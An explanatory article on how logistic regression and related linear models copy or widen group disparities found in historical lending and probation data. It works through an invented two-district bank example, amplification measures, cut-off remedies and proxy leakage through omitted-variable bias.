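# Why logistic regression and other linear models can amplify bias in training data that reflects historical inequality

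## How does a logistic regression learn from an unequal past?

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a person on probation will reoffend. It multiplies each recorded fact about a person by a fixed number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It learns these numbers from past cases. If those cases come from a society that treated groups unequally, its estimates will usually differ between the groups.

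In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson wrote that algorithmic prediction can "perpetuate or amplify social inequality". A model perpetuates a disparity when it reproduces it, and amplifies it when the model's output shows a larger disparity than its training records did, on a stated measure. The measure must be stated because a disparity can grow on one measure and stay the same on another. Both effects can occur in logistic regression and other linear models, which all score people by a weighted sum of their inputs.

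### Where such models are in use

Logistic regression "remains the workhorse of credit risk modelling" because lenders can interpret it, auditors can check it and regulators know it, according to *FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026). A lender can write such a model as a scorecard, a table of points. In an example scorecard from *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026), an applicant gains 8 points for never having been 30 to 59 days late with a payment, loses 13 for having been that late once, and loses 29 for two or more times. An applicant with a monthly income of up to 3,000 loses 4 points.

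Banks are increasingly using models more flexible than logistic regression. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that European supervisors found mainly models built from decision trees in credit scoring when they held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks that use AI. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. They also note that nobody has settled whether logistic regression counts as AI under European law, so a survey of "AI models" may well miss it. The banks tended to replace their older tools with the new models or run both, according to ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025).

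In England and Wales, the prison and probation service uses two logistic regressions to predict violent reoffending, one of them specifically for homicide, wounding and other serious non-sexual violence. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the service's risk scores inform pre-sentence reports, the choice of rehabilitation programmes and the allocation of cases, though no decision is based on a score alone. Both models are part of a larger assessment system, OASys. Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025, according to figures the campaign group Statewatch published in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily*. The government planned to start replacing the system in 2026.

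### A bank with two districts

In an invented example, a bank has records of 2,000 past loan applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups differ in a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect lending. Most of group A lives in a district called North, and most of group B lives in a district called South. The bank approved 70% of applicants from North and 30% of applicants from South, regardless of group.

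| | Group A | Group B | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 applicants, 560 approvals | 200 applicants, 140 approvals | 70% |
| South | 200 applicants, 60 approvals | 800 applicants, 240 approvals | 30% |
| Both districts | 620 approvals (62%) | 380 approvals (38%) | 50% |

Within each district, the bank approved groups A and B at the same rate. Overall, it approved 62% of A and 38% of B, a gap of 24 percentage points that arose entirely because the two groups tended to live in different districts.

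Now the bank wants a model to do the work. Each fact that the model receives about an applicant is a feature; here there is only one, the district, with x = 1 for North and x = 0 for South. The label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, in this case 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. (Credit models more often predict default. A model of approvals predicts what the bank's own staff would have done.) The model then has the form

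p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w·x)))

where p is the predicted probability of approval. The number w is the weight of the feature. With several features there are several weights, and w·x stands for the sum of each weight times its feature. The number b, the intercept, is the score of someone whose features are all zero. The sum b + w·x can take any value, positive or negative, and the rest of the formula squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1.

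Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 70% chance means odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w·x, so the weighted sum is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. As a feature increases, the probability rises if the feature's weight is positive and falls if it is negative.

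Each weight is the same for every person. One more late payment shifts the log-odds by the same amount for a rich applicant and a poor one, unless the developer has added a feature that combines late payments with income. Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much of their structure comes from data, from level 0 (rules that people wrote) to level 4 (neural networks). They put logistic regression at level 1, since a developer fixes the form beforehand and the data determine only the numbers. Medina-Olivares and colleagues point out that, because of this rigidity, the model tends to miss curved relationships and interactions between features. This isn't a problem in the two-district bank, where the model has two numbers, b and w, to match two approval rates.

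### How fitting finds the weights

Fitting means choosing b and w to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice, a computer does this by minimising a total penalty. The penalty for each past applicant is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the bank's actual decision, so a confident wrong prediction is penalised far more than a hesitant one. For an applicant given a 70% chance of approval, the penalty is −ln(0.70), about 0.36, if the bank approved the loan and −ln(0.30), about 1.20, if it refused.

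The bank approved 700 of the 1,000 applicants from North. Predicting a 50% chance of approval for each applicant gives an average penalty of 0.69. Predicting 90% raises the average to 0.76, because each of the 300 refusals then gets a much larger penalty. The average is lowest, at 0.61, when the prediction is exactly 70%, the approval rate in the records.

The computer finds the weights through small corrections. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) show in *Speech and Language Processing* that each record changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error (predicted probability minus label) times the value of the feature. If b and w start at zero, every applicant gets a 50% probability of approval. The model then predicts 500 approvals in North, but the records show 700, so w increases. This makes the total number of predicted approvals too high, so b decreases. The corrections stop when predicted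 approvals equal recorded approvals in both districts, 700 in North and 300 in South.

For South, x is 0, so b must equal ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.85. For North, b + w must equal ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The weight w is the difference between these values, about 1.69, which means that living in North multiplies an applicant's odds of approval by 5.4.

Another analyst with the same records and the same feature would get the same −0.85 and 1.69, because the penalty of a logistic regression is convex, meaning it has a single lowest point and no other low points where the search could get stuck. Neural networks do not have this guarantee. The model was not given the applicants' group. The weight reflects a difference between districts, and it affects A and B differently only because 80% of the applicants from North belong to A and 80% of those from South belong to B.

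### A probability is not yet a decision

The fitted model gives every applicant from North a probability of 0.70 and every applicant from South 0.30. The bank has to turn these probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. The usual textbook rule is to approve applicants with a probability above 0.5 and refuse the rest. Under that rule everyone from North gets a loan and nobody from South does, whereas the old bank refused 300 people in North and approved 300 in South.

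Whoever uses the model chooses the cut-off, which is not learned during fitting. A bank could set it at 0.8 or 0.2, or pass the probability to a loan officer instead. Among the banks in the European workshops, AI models for credit scoring mostly supported human decisions, but small retail loans were sometimes approved automatically. When a person weighs the score against other evidence, the rule above describes the model's recommendation but not necessarily the final decision.

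### Three ways inequality gets into the records

So far the 70% and the 30% have had no history. They could have come about in quite different ways.

Applicants from South might really have been less able to repay. Wages there might be lower and savings smaller because earlier generations could not buy homes elsewhere or get better jobs. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias and stress that it remains even with perfect measurement and sampling. The objection is to the conditions that the records accurately describe. Mayson makes the same point about crime. She argues that where offending does differ between racial groups, the difference reflects segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity rather than an inborn propensity.

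Or the applicants from South might have been just as creditworthy, and the bank's staff marked them down anyway. Then the data has label bias, because "approved" is a poor stand-in for "would have repaid", especially for applicants from South. Arrest records are the standard example. Mayson notes that black and white Americans use marijuana at about equal rates, but police have arrested black people for it much more often. A model that predicts arrest will therefore overstate the difference in drug use.

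The third possibility concerns who is in the records. Suresh and Guttag call it representation bias when the data contain too few cases from part of the population for a model to work well there. A data set from smartphone apps, for instance, will underrepresent older and poorer people. Even a fair sample can have this problem, since a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the cases. The two-district bank has equal numbers from A and B, which rules out the simplest version of the problem, but it could still have lost the strongest applicants from South to a rival lender before they applied.

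These histories can affect one another. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a loop in lending in which scores affect who gets loans, loans affect repayment histories, and those histories go into the next round of scores. An unfair refusal in one decade can therefore lead to a real difference in credit records in the next.

All three histories can produce the same 2,000 rows, and so the same intercept and weight, which means you can't tell from the fitted numbers which history produced them. But the remedies differ a great deal. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One finds that her smile detector makes more mistakes on women, so she collects more pictures of women, and it improves. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates poorly. He also collects more data on women, but his model doesn't improve, because the people who supplied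 both the old and new ratings underrated women. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that the type of bias matters when they generated artificial data with one bias at a time. Adjusting the decisions after training dealt with many kinds of bias, but worked less well when the labels were biased.

### The argument in steps

Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If an event happened more often to one group in the records, an accurate model will predict it more often for that group. Showing that the model amplifies this disparity takes a further argument, because a model could reproduce the disparity without enlarging it.

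1. The labels contain a gap between the groups.
2. Some features that the model may lawfully use track group membership, as district does here. Such features are proxies.
3. Weights that use the proxies match the labels better, so fitting selects them.
4. The same weights then apply to everyone, whatever their group.
5. The decisions therefore show a wider gap than the labels did.

In the two-district bank, the first four steps are true by construction. Together they explain how a gap in the records can reappear in a model's scores even if the model was never given anyone's group. They don't explain why the gap should grow, so much of the argument depends on whether the "therefore" in the last step is justified. Each step needs examining, starting with the last.

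## When does the model copy a gap, and when does it widen it?

The two-district bank's model copies the gap in the records as long as it only outputs probabilities. Its probabilities average 62% for group A and 38% for group B, exactly the old approval rates. The gap grows when the bank applies a cut-off of 0.5, because everyone from North then gets a loan and nobody from South does. Approval rises to 80% in group A and falls to 20% in group B, which widens the gap from 24 percentage points to 60.

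The model copies a gap because of how fitting works, and under a few conditions this happens with any data. Whether a cut-off then widens the gap depends on where people's predicted probabilities lie relative to it, and in some cases it closes the gap instead.

### Why the averages match the records

Fitting stops when the corrections to each weight cancel out, so in the finished model every feature satisfies

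sum of x·(p − y) = 0

where the sum runs over all past applicants, y is the label and p − y is the prediction error. Statisticians call these the score equations.

The intercept behaves like a feature that is 1 for everybody. With x = 1, the equation requires the predicted probabilities to add up to the number of recorded approvals. Now give the model a group indicator, a feature that is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. All the terms for B drop out, which leaves

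sum of p over group A = sum of y over group A.

Dividing both sides by the size of group A shows that the average predicted probability in A equals A's recorded approval rate. Subtracting the original equation from the intercept's equation gives the same result for B. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide to testing predictive models, uses this argument to show that the average prediction matches the average recorded outcome in every category of a feature coded with indicators, such as district or income band.

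Actuaries call the match in totals the balance property, because they want an insurer's prices to add up to the losses they cover. In *The Balance Property*, Wüthrich (2026) credits the statisticians Nelder and Wedderburn with proving it for this family of models. He stresses that the result depends only on the fitting procedure, not on how the data arose. A logistic regression can be far too generous to some individuals and far too harsh to others, and still get each group's average right.

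The match is exact only on the training data, and new applicants will differ somewhat. It also depends on the logistic formula. Wüthrich shows that models that turn the weighted sum into a prediction in another way generally lose the match. It also fails if the developer adds a penalty on large weights, a common way to keep a model from relying on quirks of a small sample. The *Probability calibration* page in the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, claims the balance property only for logistic regression without a penalty.

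The effect of a penalty is easy to work out. If it adds (λ/2)·w² to the total for each weight w, the equation for group A becomes

sum of (p − y) over group A = −λ·w

where w is now the weight on the group indicator and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If w is positive, the model predicts slightly too few approvals for A. If the penalty spares the intercept, the overall total still has to match, so the model predicts slightly too many for B. The penalty has then narrowed the average gap.

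### What happens when the model never sees the group

The bank's model has no group indicator, so fitting it guarantees that average predictions match the actual rates in North and South, but not in groups A and B. The group averages still match because the old bank treated A and B alike within each district, so 70% is the correct rate for both groups in North and 30% is correct for both in South. Group A's average is therefore 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If the bank added a group indicator to this model, the indicator's weight would be zero.

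If the bank had treated applicants from the same district differently, the averages would not match. In the table below, the bank always approves 700 applicants from North and 300 from South, so a model that uses only the district is the same in every row.

| Old bank's practice within each district | Recorded approval, A and B | Recorded gap | Average prediction, A and B | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
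| Same rate for both groups | 62% and 38% | 24 points | 62% and 38% | 24 points |
| A's rate 25 points higher | 70% and 30% | 40 points | 62% and 38% | 24 points |
| B's rate 25 points higher | 54% and 46% | 8 points | 62% and 38% | 24 points |

In the second row, the old staff preferred A's applicants to B's from the same district. Part of the gap therefore had nothing to do with district, and a model given only the district doesn't reproduce that part. People who recommend removing race or sex from the data usually have this case in mind.

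The third row shows the opposite case. Perhaps B's applicants had steadier jobs than their neighbours from A, or a support scheme helped them. Their advantage within each district offset most of the disadvantage of living in South. A model that isn't given the group reflects the disadvantage of living in South but not B's advantage within each district, so the average gap triples before anyone chooses a cut-off. Leaving the group out narrows the average gap when the better-off group also did better among people with the same features, and widens it when that group did worse. A flexible model given only the district would produce the same figures, since 70% and 30% are the right rates for the two districts.

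### What the cut-off does

A cut-off of 0.5 rounds every probability to 0 or 1. In the bank example, it raises the probability of approval by 30 points for everyone from North and lowers it by 30 for everyone from South. Since 80% of group A lives in North, its approval rate rises by 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18 points. Group B's rate falls by 18 points, so the gap grows by 36 points.

The cut-off widens the gap more when the feature is a weaker predictor of approval. Suppose the old bank had approved 55% of North and 45% of South. The recorded gap between A and B would be only 6 points, but the cut-off would still approve everyone in North and nobody in South, producing a gap of 60 points. If the bank had itself approved everyone in North and nobody in South, the recorded gap would already be 60 points and the cut-off would not change it.

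This assumes that the cut-off falls between the two districts' approval rates. Suppose a more lenient bank had approved 90% of North and 60% of South, which means 84% of group A and 66% of group B. Both districts' rates would be above 0.5, so the model would approve everyone and the 18-point gap would disappear. If a stricter bank had approved 40% of North and 10% of South, the model would refuse everyone, and there would again be no gap.

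*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on training fairer models, proves how much the gap between two groups' average probabilities can differ from the gap between their decision rates. If one group's probabilities lie just above 0.5 and the other's just below, the averages are almost equal, but the decision rates differ by nearly 100 percentage points. If both groups' probabilities lie well above 0.5, the decisions are the same, but the averages can still differ, though by no more than 50 points because all the probabilities are between 0.5 and 1. No fixed conversion factor relates the two gaps, so an auditor who has checked only the average scores does not know how much the decisions will differ.

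Real applicants have more than one feature, and their scores spread over a range. The public simulation *How Bias Enters a Model* shows the effect of the cut-off under those conditions. It generates 10,000 cases, about half in group a and half in group b, with two numerical features. The first is unrelated to group, and the second is one standard deviation higher on average in group b. The probability of a positive label depends only on the two features and random noise, so the labels contain no discrimination. They are positive for 51% of group a and 65% of group b.

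The simulation then fits a logistic regression to the two features, leaving out group membership. The model's average predicted probabilities are about 50% for group a and 66% for group b, close to the label rates. But at a cut-off of 0.5, it predicts a positive label for 51% of group a and 76% of group b, so the gap grows from 14 points in the labels to 25 in the predictions.

Only group b's rate changed. The probabilities in group a centre on 0.5, so rounding up and rounding down cancel out. Most of group b's probabilities are above 0.5, so rounding raises its rate overall. Among people whose true label was negative, the model wrongly gave a positive label to 31% in group a and 54% in group b. If a positive label means suspected fraud, honest members of group b are far more likely to be suspected than honest members of group a.

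### Measures that disagree

So far "gap" has meant a difference in rates. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines amplification in the same way, as the gap between groups in the predictions minus the gap in the labels. The paper studies software that marks school science tests, and compares pupils who are still learning English with pupils who are not. It shows that amplification splits into the difference between the groups in undeserved passes and the difference in undeserved fails, each measured as a share of the whole group.

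The bank's model approves 240 members of group A whom the old staff refused, but only 60 such members of group B. It also refuses 240 members of B whom the staff approved, but only 60 such members of A. With 1,000 people in each group, each kind of error widens the gap in approval rates by 18 percentage points, for a total of 36. Nobody at the bank intended this, and the rule doesn't use group membership.

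The disparate impact ratio divides the two rates instead of subtracting them. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the main legal test in the United States is the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Both the old bank and the model fail this test, the bank with a ratio of 38/62, or 0.61, and the model with a lower ratio of 20/80, or 0.25. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* cautions that the rule doesn't account for chance, so in small groups it can miss a real disparity or flag one that is only noise.

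The difference between two groups' rates can shrink while their ratio grows. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) studies a screening system that raises an alert when enough of a person's attributes match a profile. In census data, raising the threshold from three matches to seven cut the alert rate from 69.6% to 7.7% for Asian and Pacific Islander men, and from 16.9% to 0.1% for black women. The difference fell from about 53 percentage points to under 8, while the ratio rose from 4 to 107. Whether the disparity grew therefore depends on whether it is measured by how many extra people it affects or by how unevenly the burden falls.

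A third measure does not use groups. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) defines amplification as E[h(x) − y], the share of yes-decisions minus the share of yes-labels. Here h(x) is the model's decision for a person with features x, y is that person's label, and E is the average over everyone. The bank's model approves 1,000 people, as many as the old staff did, so this measure is zero even though the group gap has more than doubled. Within each group, the measure is +18 percentage points for A and −18 for B.

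Work on amplification in machine learning began with a fourth measure, each group's share of a predicted category. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that women appeared in 67% of the training pictures labelled "cooking" but in 84% of the pictures a model labelled "cooking". They counted the difference as amplification and averaged it over many activities. For the bank, the measure compares A's share of approvals in the training data, 62%, with its share of the model's approvals, 80%.

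Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed in *Directional Bias Amplification* that this measure can mislead when the groups differ in size. In one of their examples, 30 of 90 people in the first group (33%) have a positive label, compared with 20 of 30 in the second (67%). But the first group is larger and holds 60% of the positive labels, so the 2017 measure counts it as the favoured group. If a model then gives positive labels to everyone in the second group and nobody in the first, the gap grows from 33 points to 100, yet the measure is −0.6, which would indicate a large reduction in bias.

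Their replacement takes the change from recorded rate to predicted rate within each group, counts it as positive if it strengthens the existing association, and averages over groups and decisions. In the example above, it gives +0.33. With two groups and one decision, it always equals half the growth in the gap, so its value for the bank is 0.18.

In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) propose an alternative measure. They test how well a separate model can guess the decision from the group, first using the true labels and then the predictions, and take the relative change. They ranked nine image classifiers on five measures. The classifier that relied most on gender, according to an independent test, ranked as the strongest amplifier on their measure and on Wang and Russakovsky's, but second from the bottom on the 2017 measure. Tokas and colleagues advise against using their measure for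 hiring. If 200 men and 100 women apply and a firm hires 50 men and 25 women, it hires 25% of each group, but their measure would indicate bias because the raw numbers differ.

| Measure, applied to the two-district bank | Records | Decisions at 0.5 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in approval rates | 24 points | 60 points | 36 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.61 | 0.25 | Yes, further from 1 |
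| E[h(x) − y], over everyone | 50% approved | 50% approved | None |
| Group A's share of approvals (2017) | 62% | 80% | 0.18 |
| Wang and Russakovsky's measure | Rates of 62% and 38% | Rates of 80% and 20% | 0.18 |

All these measures use the labels as their baseline. A model that reproduced the old bank's decisions perfectly would score zero, however unjust those decisions were. Wang and Russakovsky make this point and warn against reading a lack of amplification as fairness when the labels come from something like arrest records. For COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, they found almost no amplification but large racial differences in false alarms.

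### Even the best possible model widens gaps

Leino and colleagues tested mathematically whether the gap widens because logistic regression is too crude, in which case a better model would avoid the problem. They studied the most accurate classifier possible for a certain kind of data.

They assumed that each feature follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) within the yes-cases and within the no-cases, with the same spread in both but different averages. Within each class the features are independent of one another. Two numbers then settle everything. One is p*, the share of yes-labels. The other is D, the distance between the average yes-case and the average no-case, measured in standard deviations. A large D means that the features separate the classes well. Their Proposition 1 gives the over-prediction of the best possible classifier as

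B = 1 − p* − (1 − p*)·Φ(β + D/2) − p*·Φ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p*/(1 − p*)) / D

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

When p* = 3/4 and D = 1/2, three quarters of the labels are yes and the features are weak. Then β = −ln(3)/0.5, or about −2.20. Φ(−1.95) is about 0.026 and Φ(−2.45) is about 0.007, so B = 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.026 − 0.75 × 0.007, or about 0.24. The best possible classifier therefore predicts yes for about 99% of people, although only 75% have a yes-label.

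It does so because the features almost never provide enough evidence to outweigh the starting odds of three to one. With a single feature, a person would have to score nearly two standard deviations below the average no-case for "no" to be the better guess. The formula gives the following results for stronger features, with p* still at 3/4.

| Distance D between the classes | Share predicted yes | Accuracy |
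|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 94.5% |

At D = 0.5, the classifier is barely more accurate than predicting yes for everybody, which would be right 75% of the time. As the features improve, the share of yes predictions falls towards the true 75%. If the labels are split evenly, B is zero at every value of D, because errors in the two directions cancel out.

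The proposition concerns a single population, but it applies to each group separately when the best classifier has group membership as an input. Suppose that 75% of one group and 25% of another have yes-labels. With D = 0.5, the classifier predicts yes for about 99% of the first group and, by symmetry, about 1% of the second, so the gap grows from 50 points to nearly 98.

Leino and colleagues tested this pattern on four real data sets using naive Bayes, a classifier built on the same assumptions. In a drug consumption data set with fairly weak features (D = 0.86), 78% of the labels belonged to the larger class, and the model over-predicted that class by 12 percentage points. In a breast cancer data set with stronger features (D = 1.81), 63% of the labels belonged to the larger class, and the model over-predicted it by 2 points. They chose data that roughly fitted the assumptions, so the results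 are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

With enough data of this kind, logistic regression learns the same classifier. The over-prediction is therefore not an error in the weights, and any change that removes it makes the decisions less accurate. (Leino and colleagues also describe a second, avoidable kind that occurs when gradient descent has too few examples.) The same is true of the two-district bank. Among rules that use only the district, the most accurate is to approve North and refuse South, which matches 70% of the old decisions. A neural network trained on the same column would learn that rule too.

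"Accurate" here means as accurate as the features allow. A model that predicted every label correctly would reproduce the gap in the labels without widening it. The widening comes from combining weak features with a cut-off, and lenders and courts usually have only weak features.

Experiments with neural networks broadly support this. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing. They turned some of the pictures into negatives to create two artificial groups, and controlled how strongly group and label were linked. The networks consistently amplified the bias except when group and label were unrelated or one fully determined the other. Amplification generally grew with the strength of the link until the link was nearly perfect, unlike in the bank example, where a weak link with district produced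 the largest effect. This is probably because the networks could also use the garment itself, so a weak link with group added little information.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to use the probabilities without rounding them to yes or no. Insurers do something close to this, since premiums can rise smoothly with predicted risk. A lender could likewise vary the interest rate. The group with the worse record still pays more, because the average gap stays as it was in the records, but no cut-off widens that gap. The remedy doesn't help where the outcome has to be yes or no. It also fails if a loan officer treats every score below 0.5 as a refusal.

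Moving the cut-off takes little effort and sometimes works very well. Wang and Russakovsky found that one of the 2017 image models predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures when only 71.2% showed men. They shifted the cut-off until the two shares matched. This reduced amplification on the 2017 measure from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction reduced it only to 0.021.

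That recipe changes nothing for the two-district bank, because its total approvals already match the records. The bank has only two scores, so a common cut-off can produce a gap of 60 points or, if it approves or refuses everybody, no gap. No common cut-off can reproduce the original gap of 24 points. Moving the cut-off can also make the bank's errors costlier. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* notes that 0.5 is the best cut-off when the scores are true probabilities and both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a bad loan costs three times as much as a missed good one, the best cut-off is 0.75, and a bank that moves away from it to narrow a gap loses money.

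Another option is to use a separate cut-off for each group. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) notes that this changes only the last step, so the model doesn't need retraining. Benger and Ligett (2026) explain in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that separate cut-offs are often necessary because a single cut-off gives the most accurate decisions but usually cannot also give the groups equal selection rates or equal error rates.

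*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a score predicts an unwanted outcome that occurs in 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Separate cut-offs that equalise the error rates reduce overall accuracy only slightly, from 75.1% to 72.9%, but they make the label "high-risk" much less reliable in group B. Under the common cut-off, 68.5% of the people in group B who received the label had the outcome, compared with 53.9% under separate cut-offs. Separate cut-offs also require the bank to look up each applicant's group and base the decision partly on it, which the rules on sensitive attributes were meant to prevent.

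Finally, the bank can draw lots. If it approves each applicant with the probability that the model gives, North's approval rate is 70% and South's is 30%, and the group gap returns to 24 points. To reach a chosen selection rate with as few mistaken approvals as possible, Benger and Ligett approve everyone above a certain score, refuse everyone below it, and draw lots only among people who have exactly that score.

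To restore the old approval rates with group-specific lots, the two-district bank would approve 620 of group A's 800 applicants from North and none of its applicants from South. In group B, it would approve all 200 applicants from North and 180 of the 800 from South.

| Rule | Approval, A and B | Gap | Agreement with the old decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 for everyone | 80% and 20% | 60 points | 70% |
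| Lots at the model's probabilities | 62% and 38% | 24 points | 58% |
| Group-specific lots, old rates | 62% and 38% | 24 points | 63% |
| Group-specific lots, equal rates | 50% and 50% | 0 points | 58% |
| Approve everyone | 100% and 100% | 0 points | 50% |

Restoring the old gap lowers agreement with the old decisions by 12 points if the bank ignores group and by 7 if it uses group. Closing the gap completely, while approving as many people as before, lowers agreement by 12 points. How much of that is a real loss depends on how sound the old decisions were. If they accurately judged who would repay, the bank gives up profit and some borrowers get loans they cannot afford. If the staff marked South down unfairly, some of the drop in agreement comes from the bank no longer repeating old mistakes.

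Drawing lots has its own drawback, which no measure of accuracy reflects. Two people from the same district with identical files can get different decisions, and the only reason the bank can give the person it refuses is chance.

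## How do proxies carry race or sex into a model that never sees them?

In the two-district bank, the old staff treated both groups alike within each district. Suppose they had instead judged people by group alone, approving 62% of group A and 38% of group B in both districts. The gap is still 24 percentage points, but now all of it is direct discrimination. The bank then deletes the group column and fits a logistic regression with district as the input.

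| | Group A | Group B | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 applicants, 496 approvals | 200 applicants, 76 approvals | 57.2% |
| South | 200 applicants, 124 approvals | 800 applicants, 304 approvals | 42.8% |

The staff did not use district in any of these decisions. North has the higher approval rate only because most of the people they favoured live there, but that difference is enough to give North a positive weight in the fitted model. The model's probabilities average 54.3% for group A and 45.7% for group B, so deleting the column narrows the average gap from 24 points to 8.6. A cut-off of 0.5 then widens the gap to 60 points, because it again approves everyone from North and nobody from South, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

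The old staff approved 124 of the 200 members of group A who live in South. The model refuses all 200 because it scores them like their neighbours. Discrimination through a proxy also harms people who were not targets of the original discrimination.

### How a deleted feature leaks into the weights

Linear regression, which predicts the outcome itself as a weighted sum, shows the mechanism exactly. Let y be the outcome, x a permitted feature and g the group, with g = 1 for A and g = 0 for B. Suppose the best-fitting model with both features is

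y = a + βx + γg + e

where e is the remaining error. The weight γ is the direct effect of group, meaning the average difference in outcome between members of A and B who have the same x. Now predict the group from the feature:

g = c + δx + v

Here v is the part of group membership that x does not predict. Substituting this line into the first gives

y = (a + γc) + (β + γδ)x + (e + γv)

Both e and v are uncorrelated with x, so a model fitted without g gives x the weight β + γδ. The extra term γδ is zero only if group makes no difference among people with the same x (γ = 0) or x carries no information about group (δ = 0).

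In the bank example, β is 0 because the staff ignored district, and γ is 0.24. Group A makes up 80% of North and 20% of South, so δ is 0.6. The weight on district becomes 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144, which is the difference between the approval rates in North (57.2%) and South (42.8%). Economists call this shift away from β omitted-variable bias. Fitting produces 0.144 because it is the best weight for predicting approvals from district alone, even though it is a biased estimate of β.

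*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) gives an example with 100 invented defendants, half of them black. Eight in ten of the black defendants and three in ten of the white ones have a criminal record. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing a court date, and being black adds 33.0. When race is dropped, the weight on a record rises to 70.7 points. The formula accounts for this increase. Here δ is the share of defendants with a record who are black minus the same share among those without one, or about 0.505, and 33.0 × 0.505 is about 16.7 points.

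The same algebra gives the gap between the average predictions for A and B. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' averages of x, which is 0.6 in the bank. The gap is βΔ + γ when the model includes the group and βΔ + γδΔ when it doesn't. The product δΔ equals R², the share of the variation in group membership that the feature accounts for. Removing the group therefore leaves the indirect part of the gap, βΔ, unchanged and shrinks the direct part from γ to γR². In the bank, R² is 0.36, and 0.36 × 24 gives the 8.6 points.

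Logistic regression follows the formula only roughly, because its weighted sum gives the log-odds and not the outcome. If the bank keeps the group column, the weight on group is 0.979. From this, the formula predicts a weight of 0.587 on district when the bank removes that column, and the fitted weight is 0.580.

The discrepancy can be larger. Suppose half of each group has a steady job, so having one carries no information about group. A steady job raises the approval rate from 50% to 90% in group A and from 10% to 50% in group B. In both groups the odds rise ninefold, which corresponds to a weight of 2.20. Without the group column, the approval rates are 30% for people without a steady job and 70% for people with one, and the weight falls to 1.69 even though δ is zero. A linear regression would give 0.40 with or without the group column. Comparing logistic weights before and after deleting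 race therefore measures this shrinkage as well as the proxy effect.

### Many weak proxies make a strong one

Real lenders have more information than an applicant's district. Suppose the bank adds more features that, like district, each apply to 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and that within each group the features are unrelated to one another. As before, the old staff judged by group alone.

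| Number of proxies | Average gap in probabilities | Approved at a cut-off of 0.5, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 points | 80% and 20% |
| 3 | 15.1 points | 90% and 10% |
| 5 | 17.8 points | 94% and 6% |
| 9 | 20.1 points | 98% and 2% |

As the number of proxies grows, they identify the group almost perfectly, and the average gap rises back towards 24 points. The decisions become far more lopsided than the staff's. With nine proxies, the bank approves an applicant whenever at least five point to group A.

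No single proxy has to be strong. In a linear model, a feature shared by 60% of group A and 40% of group B restores only 4% of the direct gap, or about one point, but fifty such features restore 68%, or about 16 points. A feature unrelated to group can also strengthen a proxy. Age may be unrelated to race, but if income depends on both, income adjusted for age predicts race better than income alone.

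An auditor who checks features one at a time will miss a proxy formed by several features together. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) therefore search through combinations, which they call components. A component is the model's weighted sum with each term multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Its association is its squared correlation with the sensitive attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions. A component counts as a proxy if both exceed thresholds that the auditor sets. Finding the most influential component above a given association is an optimisation problem, which their program solved in under a second. A simplified version of the search can raise false alarms but never misses a proxy.

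Yeom and colleagues tested this on data from 1,994 American communities. They removed the features that measured race directly and trained a linear regression to predict violent crime rates from 90 social and economic features. The feature most closely related to a community's racial make-up had an association of 0.73 with it. A combination of 58 features reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions. Exempting any single feature made little difference, because others could take its place.

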